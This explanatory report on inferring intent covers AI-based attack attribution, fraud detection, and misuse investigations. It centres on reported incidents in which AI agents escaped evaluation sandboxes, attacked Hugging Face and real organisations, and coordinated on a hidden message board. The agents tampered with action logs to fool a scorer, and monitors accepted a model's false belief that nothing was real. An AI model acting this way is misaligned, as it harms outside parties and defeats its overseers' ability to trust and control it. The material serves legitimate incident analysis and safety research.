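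GPT-5 also scored highest at detecting false flags, with an F1 of 0.68, while the weakest model scored 0.29. As with Olympic Destroyer, a false flag shows that the attacker intended to mislead, but not why they attacked.

The researchers sorted the models' failures into three overlapping types. Contradictory sources played a part in 36% of cases for general-purpose models and 26% for security agents, unfamiliar threats in 34% and 31%, and misleading correlations in 20% and 12%. In one misleading correlation, an agent attributed suspicious traffic at a financial network to the well-known malware QakBot because the technical clues looked similar, but the traffic came from different malware, IcedID. An analyst who then inferred the motive from QakBot's usual customers would be basing a guess on a wrong identification. The study tested the models on identifying techniques and groups, among other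 tasks, but not motives.

*Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) had the most ambitious aim, to infer how attackers think. Its data came from Operation 418, an experiment in which security professionals spent two days attacking a simulated company network. A language model, apparently GPT-4o mini, grouped the alerts from an intrusion-detection system into separate actions, then matched each action to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue.

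The attackers had also kept notes on their actions, tools and objectives. The researchers used a language model to extract techniques from these notes and judged the log-based system against the result. The types of activity the system identified were usually in the notes too, but it missed much of what the notes recorded. It detected more than 90% of early activity that was visible on the network, such as scanning, and much less of what happened later or inside a machine. The traffic was encrypted, so the system had access only to details such as timing, size and destination.

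Hans and colleagues suggest that changes of tool or tactic could reveal traits such as loss aversion, risk tolerance and persistence. But an attacker who keeps trying the same server may be persistent by temperament, may have orders to get into that server, or may have run out of ideas. The scores apply only to attack techniques, not to these traits or to the attackers' objectives, although the notes contained stated objectives.

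### The missing answer key

Shinde and Doshi acknowledge that "ground truth on an adversary's preferences is usually not available". Criminals and spies rarely explain themselves, and when they do, as the Amazon Q intruder did, they may be lying. Researchers therefore use simulated attacks, where they know every step, but the people carrying them out are doing a job or taking part in an experiment, so they don't have a criminal's or a spy's reasons.

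Famous cases such as NotPetya could provide some answers, but few have a motive that everyone accepts. A language model's training data may also include the published explanation. If the model labeled NotPetya as sabotage, researchers would have to find out whether the label was based on the code or on news reports in the training data.

A better test of intent would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could repeat an exercise like Operation 418, secretly telling some participants to steal designs and others to prepare an extortion attempt, and stop some of the attacks early. They could then score the software on whether it identified the assigned goal and whether it flagged cases where the evidence was insufficient. The exercise still couldn't test whether software can infer motive, because all the participants would be there for the experiment.

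## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The companies and researchers who investigated published four accounts of the break-in in six weeks, and each one changed the explanation of the intruder's identity or goal.

### An attacker with no name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was driving the agents. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

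Hugging Face wrote of an "adversary", as almost anyone would have. When GTG-1002 used AI agents against companies in 2025, people had chosen the targets. Hugging Face's analysts also tried to separate real damage from "decoy activity", which assumes the intruder wanted to mislead them. But according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), most of the agents' actions failed. Some of the apparent decoys may therefore have been failed attempts.

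The second account is a later technical report from OpenAI, which owned the agents. It describes how OpenAI linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face, which neither company could have done from its own records alone. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate odd activity in the company's research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal systems.

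On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software by exploiting a particular flaw. It had weakened the models' refusals for the test. The agents got past the isolation that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, and believed they had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers.

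Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test by stealing its solutions.

The log had hardly grown since 16 July. The main difference was that Hugging Face now knew the agents were taking a test. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. Without OpenAI's disclosure, an investigator would have seen five datasets about hacking, which a criminal might also want.

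A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. That is good evidence against sabotage, but a spy hoping to go unnoticed might be just as careful. According to OpenAI, the agents did modify one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although the change never reached a working product.

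### What the agents wrote

The fourth account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Besides the roughly 1,300 transcripts, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

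These records showed a motive that Hugging Face could not have found in its logs. Each ExploitGym task has a "flag", a piece of data that an agent must retrieve to prove it has broken in. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, though they didn't intend this. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the flag without breaking in.

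The agents did not submit the flag because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Many of them therefore had little use for the answers and hoped instead to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flag. The main motive for the attack was apparently this mistaken belief about scoring.

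METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers, all of which had joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
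| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30%, so Hugging Face was partly right about the solutions. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want an old transcript for what it revealed about scoring. The 60% figure is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that the scorer mattered more is fairly well supported, because many of the agents already knew how to produce the flag or were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

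Many agents had no clear plan. One agent that became a coordinator of the attack hoped to find earlier agents' logs and reasoned that even failed attempts "could have novel exploration". Some took part in experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others. Although no person ordered the attack, agents assigned parts of it to one another. An OpenAI researcher pointed out to METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed messages assigning them work.

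In the transcripts, METR also found agents writing that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These notes contradict Forlini's earlier suggestion, made in late July, that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating.

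A few agents did hold back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

An agent that recognises that an act is unauthorised and then chooses to do it is at least behaving like someone who intends it. But METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of recognition, so it is unclear how many of the 700 attackers expressed it.

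### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to look into its agents' behaviour almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. According to OpenAI, they also found that agents were using a shared internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

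The responders were right that the scanning came from a test, but this didn't show what the agents were trying to do or how far they would go. If the responders had traced the scanning to an unknown outsider, they would hardly have let it continue.

The agents carried on until the service crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face arose from these evaluations.

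The harmless explanation probably delayed a serious response by eight days. OpenAI doesn't say this directly, but it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping that one evaluation might not have protected Hugging Face, since the agents found another way out after OpenAI had closed the first. Asking why the agents were cooperating might have helped more. OpenAI reports that even after the July shutdown, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using such a board.

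### How far to trust a chain of thought

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers. The analysis agents made errors that took the researchers some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

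The analysis agents also tended to side with the attackers. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of what a command did. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR could not rule out subtler changes.

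The agents used these techniques to try to fool the automated scorer, and they made little effort to alter their chains of thought. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Investigators usually trust the log of an intruder's actions more than the intruder's own explanation, but here agents had tampered with the action log.

Outsiders can check only a little of this evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to quote just thirty raw extracts from the chains of thought and METR had to paraphrase the others. METR did say that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

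Even an authentic chain of thought can be a poor guide to why a model acts, because the model may leave out a consideration that affects its choice or write a justification for something it would have done anyway. Investigators can test for this by running the model again from the same point with different evidence and checking whether it behaves differently. METR couldn't do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, a sensible precaution that also removed the best available source of evidence about why the model acted.

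### Anthropic's change of mind

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reports three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic still had the models, and tests it later ran on them changed its conclusions.

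In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The case that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic tested the model's stated belief in several ways:

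- It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.
- It paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had committed itself to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Later in the run, the figure fell to about 15% and then almost to zero.
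- It replayed the moment of decision with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.
- It added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

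If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the stronger evidence should have made it hesitate. The replays suggest that the belief was more an excuse than a reason. But the flat statement did stop the original plan, so the model's behavior depended at least partly on whether it thought its targets were real. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state and found weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down. These tools can produce false explanations, and the company treats the result as inconclusive.

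The same tests weakened evidence that Anthropic had cited in July as a hopeful sign that newer models behaved better. An internal research model had broken into other organisations' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may have been luck, although a model with many chances to stop might eventually have done so anyway.

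Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its mistake seems to have been mainly about whether it had permission.

In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic found this case in August and has assessed it only provisionally. Across the four cases, Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. By recklessness it means a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

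Claude did not conceal its actions, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which tampered with records and disguised malicious files. But that doesn't make its reasoning trustworthy. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought for signs of dangerous behaviour, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it has given METR access to the records for an independent investigation.

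Besides the four cases, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that summer at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what happened.

In one of the further cases Anthropic disclosed in October, the trace was a web form. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped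 before sending them.

A detective reading the tip might have suspected a prank, a confused witness or someone protecting the killer, but nothing on the form would have indicated a software test. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police response that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The model probably meant to submit the form, since it was there to carry out tasks on web pages, but there is no sign that it meant to mislead a murder investigation.

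### Whether an agent can intend anything

Saying that the model "meant to" submit a form may be only a figure of speech, depending on what intent is.

On one view, an agent's intent is the goal that best predicts what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Goal-recognition software such as Ramírez and Geffner's similarly ranks goals without checking whether the machine has any internal desire for them.

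This view has the advantage that investigators can test it. If the only goal of the agents at Hugging Face had been to get answers, those that could already produce the flag should have stopped. They kept going, so "find out how to fool the scorer" predicts their behaviour better. "Pass my own test" also fails to describe the agents that gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Anthropic's replays provided a similar test for Mythos 5. The goal "avoid harming real systems" would have predicted a change of course when the evidence grew stronger, but the model's behaviour hardly changed.

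But the best prediction of what a model will do can change quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier. Behavior that depends so much on timing looks more like a tendency to carry on than a settled aim. A critic could also object that prediction is too low a standard for intent, because saying that a thermostat "wants to keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behavior very well.

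On the opposing view, only people and organisations have intent, because intent is part of how we hold someone responsible, and blaming or punishing a program is pointless. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into the word "autonomous". The agents took thousands of steps without approval, but people had chosen their goal, tools, computing power and permissions. OpenAI's intent was to measure how well its models could hack. On this view, nobody intended the break-in at Hugging Face, and the remaining question is whether OpenAI was careless.

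Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. A commenter on his post replied that prosecutors had been able to prove Morris's intent, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

Anthropic attributes recklessness to Claude, and recklessness is also a state of mind. These incidents are hard to describe without borrowing such words. Responders at Hugging Face needed to know whether the intruder would go on to destroy data or look for more test material, and they could not have learned that from OpenAI's intentions. For that purpose, it is enough to define "intent" as the goal that best predicts the agents' behaviour, whether or not the agents wanted anything in the way people do.

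This meaning of "intent" is the wrong one for deciding who is to blame, because an agent's written plan to attack Hugging Face is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. If a court had to decide whether the company was reckless, the advice its staff gave on 27 June would probably matter more than anything in the 1,300 transcripts.

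## How fraud teams infer dishonest intent from transactions

Fraud teams rarely have anything like the transcripts METR read, in which agents wrote down their reasons for attacking. They have payment records, application forms and the customer's version of events. They have one advantage over intrusion investigators: they can usually see who got the money. But this often doesn't settle intent, because an honest customer would have received the same money.

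A lender loses the same amount whether a borrower lied to get a loan or lost her job a month later, but only the lie is fraud. A student who forwards £2,000 to a stranger may be knowingly laundering stolen money, or he may think the transfer is part of a new job as a payments assistant. The fraud team has to work out whether the customer acted dishonestly, because an honest borrower needs a repayment plan and a deceived student needs a warning.

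### Four patterns

To identify loan fraud, lenders must judge whether the borrower meant to repay on the day of signing. The borrower receives the money at the start, and the first sign of trouble is a missed payment a month or more later. Lenders then check for a false employer on the application, several applications in the same week, immediate withdrawal of the whole sum, or a phone number that stopped working. Someone in financial trouble might also apply to five lenders and spend the money at once. The false employer is better evidence because the lie came before any hardship, although people also exaggerate their income to get loans they intend to repay. A borrower who made six payments and then stopped probably meant to repay, but a patient fraudster may make a few payments to qualify for a bigger loan.

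In disputed purchases, by contrast, the payoff comes last. In an example from the Federal Reserve's *Better Fraud Data. Better Defense*, a woman called Betsy orders goods on a library computer, receives them, and then tells her bank that someone must have stolen her account details. If the bank believes her, she keeps the goods and gets her money back. A bank might check where the goods were delivered and whether she had bought from the shop or used the computer before. The library computer would support Betsy's claim, since a thief would probably use an unfamiliar machine too. Delivery to her home would count against it, unless a relative had placed the order. The refund isn't evidence either way, because a real victim would get one too.

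In card testing, someone with a list of stolen card numbers charges a pound or so to each, often through a donation page, to find out which cards still work. This makes almost no money until the tester, or someone who buys the list, makes larger purchases, perhaps weeks later. A cardholder who notices a £1 charge may take it for a forgotten donation, but the charity's payment log might show 400 cards from the same device in ten minutes, most of them declined. It is hard to think of an honest reason for that. The log is good evidence that the tester wanted to find working cards, but not of whether they planned to use or sell them. The same was unclear from the script that Wiz found checking stolen cloud credentials.

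A money mule is someone whose account receives stolen money and passes it on. Criminals recruit mules on social media with fake jobs, business opportunities and offers to overpay for something the person is selling, according to FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime*. In the overpayment version, the buyer sends too much and asks the seller to forward the difference, and an honest seller might well agree.

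A bank can often spot a money mule's account because it was quiet until money began arriving from strangers and leaving within minutes. This pattern looks the same whether or not the account holder knows where the money came from. The mule usually gets a cut of each transfer, available the same day, but people tricked by a fake job are paid too, in what they think are wages. Lying to the bank about the source of the money, or carrying on after a warning, is stronger evidence of dishonest intent.

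Members of Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Of these cases, 57% involved people under 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes some of the increase to better detection and a new category for recording mules. Cifas counts these cases as "misuse of facility", meaning that the genuine account holder misused the account, but its totals don't separate people who knew what they were doing from those fooled by a recruiter.

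### Sorting cases by who made the payment

Banks used to describe the same fraud in different ways, which made their figures hard to compare. In 2019 and 2020, the US Federal Reserve led a working group on the problem that produced the FraudClassifier model. According to the Federal Reserve's *FAQs for the FraudClassifier Model*, an analyst asks who initiated the payment, then how the fraud worked, then which tactic the fraudster used, and can stop after one or two answers if the evidence runs out. Banks don't have to use the model, but the Federal Reserve reports that Payments NZ has adopted it for its members in New Zealand.

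Motive plays little part in the model. In one of its examples, a company treasurer sends her employer's money to an account she controls and uses it to pay off her debts. An analyst would classify this as embezzlement, and would still do so if she had given the money to a hospital.

If the person who made a payment had the authority to make it, the analyst has to judge intent by deciding whether someone manipulated that person or the person acted fraudulently. For example, Paul is manipulated into paying a fake invoice for roof repairs, while Betsy's case is classified under "False Claim" because she "intentionally defrauded the bank".

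Even the question of who initiated the payment can depend on intent. Betsy claims that someone else made it. If her bank believes her, it will record that an unauthorised person misused her account details and put the case in a different branch of the model. The example has a right answer only because whoever wrote it knew she was lying. If she had forgotten the purchase, her case would fit nowhere, since all twelve published examples are frauds.

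Before releasing the model, the Federal Reserve asked members of an industry group of 1,300 to classify some draft scenarios, and concluded that people found the model intuitive. If those scenarios resembled the published ones, which tell the reader who lied, the exercise was much easier than classifying real cases at a bank.

The FraudClassifier model still makes it easier to see fraud in which the account's rightful user made the payment. Banks had not consistently tracked this kind of fraud, partly because they often weren't liable for the loss, according to the Boston Fed's *The FraudClassifier model helps organizations better classify fraud involving payments* (2020).

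### Telling a scam from a bad deal

Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into making a bank transfer. The rules exclude civil disputes, such as a complaint about a builder who took a deposit and did poor work, so a refund can depend on whether the builder ever meant to do the job properly.

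The Payment Systems Regulator's *Supporting the identification of APP scams and civil disputes* (2024) defines intent to defraud as knowingly deceiving the customer about what a payment is for, in order to make a gain for oneself or someone else. It gives firms five things to consider:

- the relationship and messages between the customer and the alleged scammer
- the alleged scammer's trading status
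- whether the alleged scammer could have delivered what they promised
- how far they deceived the customer about the purpose of the payment
- what the receiving bank knows about their account

No single sign is decisive. Failing to deliver the goods isn't enough to make a sale a scam, because honest businesses fail too. Dishonesty alone isn't enough either, since a new company might falsely advertise itself as long established and still do the work it was paid for. Nor does some performance rule out fraud, because a fraudster may start a job to look genuine, or pay early investors "returns" out of later investors' money.

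The customer's bank has to judge the intent of someone it has probably never dealt with. The receiving bank knows more, but data-protection rules may limit what it can share. Firms normally have five business days to decide, or up to 35 if they pause the deadline to ask for more information. A firm that calls a claim a civil dispute has to show why.

Some firms asked for worked examples, but the Payment Systems Regulator left out case studies and detailed lists of evidence because the industry feared they would help scammers. Fraudsters would want to fake any trace that reliably clears an honest trader.

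Firms have applied the guidance very differently. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that for every £100 of losses that firms confirmed as scams, they rejected another £16 of claims as civil disputes. Five firms rejected 20% of claims by value for this reason, while others rejected 2% or less. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping, since a firm that takes claims by phone can turn away an obvious dispute before recording it. But one consumer group described two victims with essentially the same facts. One got a refund within five days and the other's bank refused, so at least one of the banks was presumably wrong.

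Most claimants get their money back. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, and firms judged 301,500 of them reimbursable, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The regulator calculates that 88% of the money was returned, but this excludes claims that firms rejected entirely. Frontier Economics calculated 65% by including every scam that firms had confirmed, some of which fall outside the rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because victims' outcomes remain inconsistent.

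### Customers who invent a scam

A refund scheme also gives customers a reason to lie. The industry calls it first-party fraud when the supposed victim is the fraudster. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value and 0.2% by number for this reason, though they suspected more. Among the 18 firms in a survey that Frontier Economics used, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rules to 2,600 afterwards. Their total value rose much less, from £2.4 million to £2.8 million, so the average suspected claim fell from £1,600 to about £1,100.

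The increase may mean that more people are making false claims for small amounts, but the evidence is weak. All of the increase came from medium and large firms that had not signed an earlier voluntary refund code. Those firms had previously refunded much less, so their customers may have had more to gain from a false claim than before. Alternatively, the firms may have become more suspicious once refunds cost them more.

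The 0.5% figure could be too low or too high. Firms told Frontier Economics that they often suspect a lie but can't prove it in time. Consumer groups replied that a firm with serious doubts can pause the deadline, and that if it doesn't, its doubts may not be well founded. Some customers whom firms rejected may also have been telling the truth.

One payment firm complained that a buyer whose trainers were the wrong colour could now say, "I've been scammed." Such a buyer might be lying to get a refund or might sincerely believe this counts as a scam. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the refund policy, so many people probably don't know what counts as a scam under it.

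### How much suspicion is enough

Banks also have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, which takes much less evidence of intent. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of several things. One is that the customer intended to hide illegal money. Another is that the transaction is unusual for the customer, or has no apparent lawful purpose, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. A bank can therefore report an unexplained payment without deciding what the customer intended.

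The dollar threshold for reporting a crime can be lower when a bank knows who is responsible. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a guide for US bank examiners, puts it at $5,000 when the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 when it can't.

In Britain, a court ruled in 2006 that suspicion means thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease isn't enough. HMRC, the tax authority, calls the threshold "very low". Bank staff also have a personal reason to report, since failing to do so can be a crime. *Is the swamped SARs regime efficacious*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, notes that the Law Commission heard evidence that this encourages defensive reporting. The authorities now receive more than 850,000 reports a year, according to the National Crime Agency's *UKFIU SARs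 Best Practice Guidance* (2025).

The mule's state of mind still matters to whether he has committed a crime, because under British law money counts as "criminal property" only if the alleged offender knows or suspects that it came from crime. A student who sincerely believes his payments job is legitimate doesn't meet that test. A bank that reports him for money laundering is in effect reporting that it suspects he knew or suspected the money came from crime, although it may have better grounds for suspecting whoever sent it.

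### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because most customers are honest. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts and 1% of them, or 100, are fraudulent. Its software detects 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 90 fraudulent accounts and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged accounts are fraudulent.

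Catching all 100 fraudulent accounts would raise the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent to only 17% (100 of 595). Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of honest accounts would raise it to 48%. With false alarms still at 5%, a second check on the flagged accounts, with the same error rates, would raise the share to 77% if the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. The bank would then miss 19 of the 100 fraudulent accounts instead of 10. In practice, the two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, because an honest customer, such as a student who has just received his first wages from abroad, can look odd in several ways at once.

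The share of knowing fraudsters is lower still. If the 90 correct alarms were all mule accounts and recruiters had deceived a third of the holders, only 60 of the 585 people, about 10%, would have meant to do anything dishonest. Whether the bank should freeze an account on those odds depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

In this example the false-positive rate is 5%, the share of honest accounts that the software flags, but people sometimes use the term for the share of alarms that are false, which is 85%. A vendor could advertise the 5% figure even though most of the alarms that the bank's staff handle are false.

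Real error rates are hard to measure, partly because a bank may never find out whether a payment it blocked was honest. It could let a random sample of flagged payments through and see which customers complained, but some customers would lose money. The British figures give only indirect evidence. Most firms in Frontier Economics' sample faced one or two complaints to the financial ombudsman for every 100 refund claims, while four firms faced between 4 and 13. A complaint doesn't prove that the firm made a mistake, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may not complain.

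### The dating apps

In GTG-15001, a fraud case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the individual conversations looked ordinary. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited supply of messages and paid for more with in-app coins, so the studio earned a small amount each time someone wanted to keep talking.

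The studio's standing instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic found that the deception and the charges were "not visible from inside any exchange". Telling a model never to admit it is a machine may be harmless if the user has chosen an AI companion but is deceptive if he thinks he has met a woman who likes him, and the two conversations could be identical word for word. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified harm, including when users mentioned a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

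A user's bank would have had even less evidence. It would have seen a customer buying coins, probably from his usual phone, and would have had no reason to doubt that he made the payment himself. An analyst using FraudClassifier who knew all the facts would put the case under manipulation, in the category for relationship and trust fraud. But someone would first have to notice the fraud, and a user who never discovered that his match was a machine would have no reason to complain.

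The evidence of intent was in how the studio built and sold the apps. The apps had a feature that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and the studio could hide a browser that sent payments to outside processors. The studio might have hidden the payments to avoid the app stores' fees, but other parts of the system are harder to explain innocently. The software invented likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, which the studio would not have needed to do if it believed its customers knew what they were buying.

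Britain's refund rules wouldn't cover these users, who were in the United States, but the regulator's test is still useful. Dishonesty alone doesn't make a sale a scam, and the users did receive the messages they paid for. But they were paying for a chance to talk to real people, and most of the profiles weren't real, so the deception was about the purpose of the payment.

The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince doubtful users. When these workers sent messages, they picked from replies that another AI model had suggested. Anthropic doesn't say how much the workers knew. Like money mules, they may have understood the scheme or thought they had found an easy job, and their pay would look the same either way.

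## How AI companies judge what a user intends

Each of the dating-app studio's conversations looked ordinary on its own, which made the studio's intent hard to judge. AI companies have the same difficulty with many other users, including virologists and purchasing managers, and often have to decide whether to cut someone off without knowing what that person wants.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles suspected misuse. Investigators start with accounts flagged by detection software, enforcement staff, an outside partner or public reporting. They review what the users did and how, and "where the evidence allows" they work out who the users are. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and may share what it learned with governments, other investigators or the public.

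Some of the detection software consists of classifiers, programs that scan exchanges with a model for particular kinds of dangerous content. A classifier can block a request without human involvement, but it analyzes little beyond the exchange itself, while an investigator can compare sessions, accounts, network addresses and payments.

The company doesn't have to decide why the user acted at any of these stages, and it can ban an account without knowing whose it is. In GTG-17001, someone in China used Claude to draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a weapon that intercepts torpedoes. The user claimed to work for a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic thought the user more likely worked for a Chinese manufacturer but couldn't name one. It banned the account anyway, because designing weapons and using Claude from China both broke its rules.

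Most of the evidence in such cases comes from companies judging their own users. Banned users rarely give their side, and courts seldom test the companies' conclusions. Companies also have reasons to look vigilant and, when the user is a competitor, to describe the conduct as sinister. Their accounts are probably more reliable about what users did than about what they wanted.

### Clues that can mislead

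Users often tell a model why they want something. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, GTG-2002, who claimed in standing instructions to Claude to be testing network security under official contracts. The rest of the work contradicted this claim, since it included "profit plans" for stolen data and ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

A user's statements can be true and still give a false impression of intent. Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report security flaws. According to Anthropic, an attacker linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, receipts for the payments would have been genuine but useless as evidence of good intentions.

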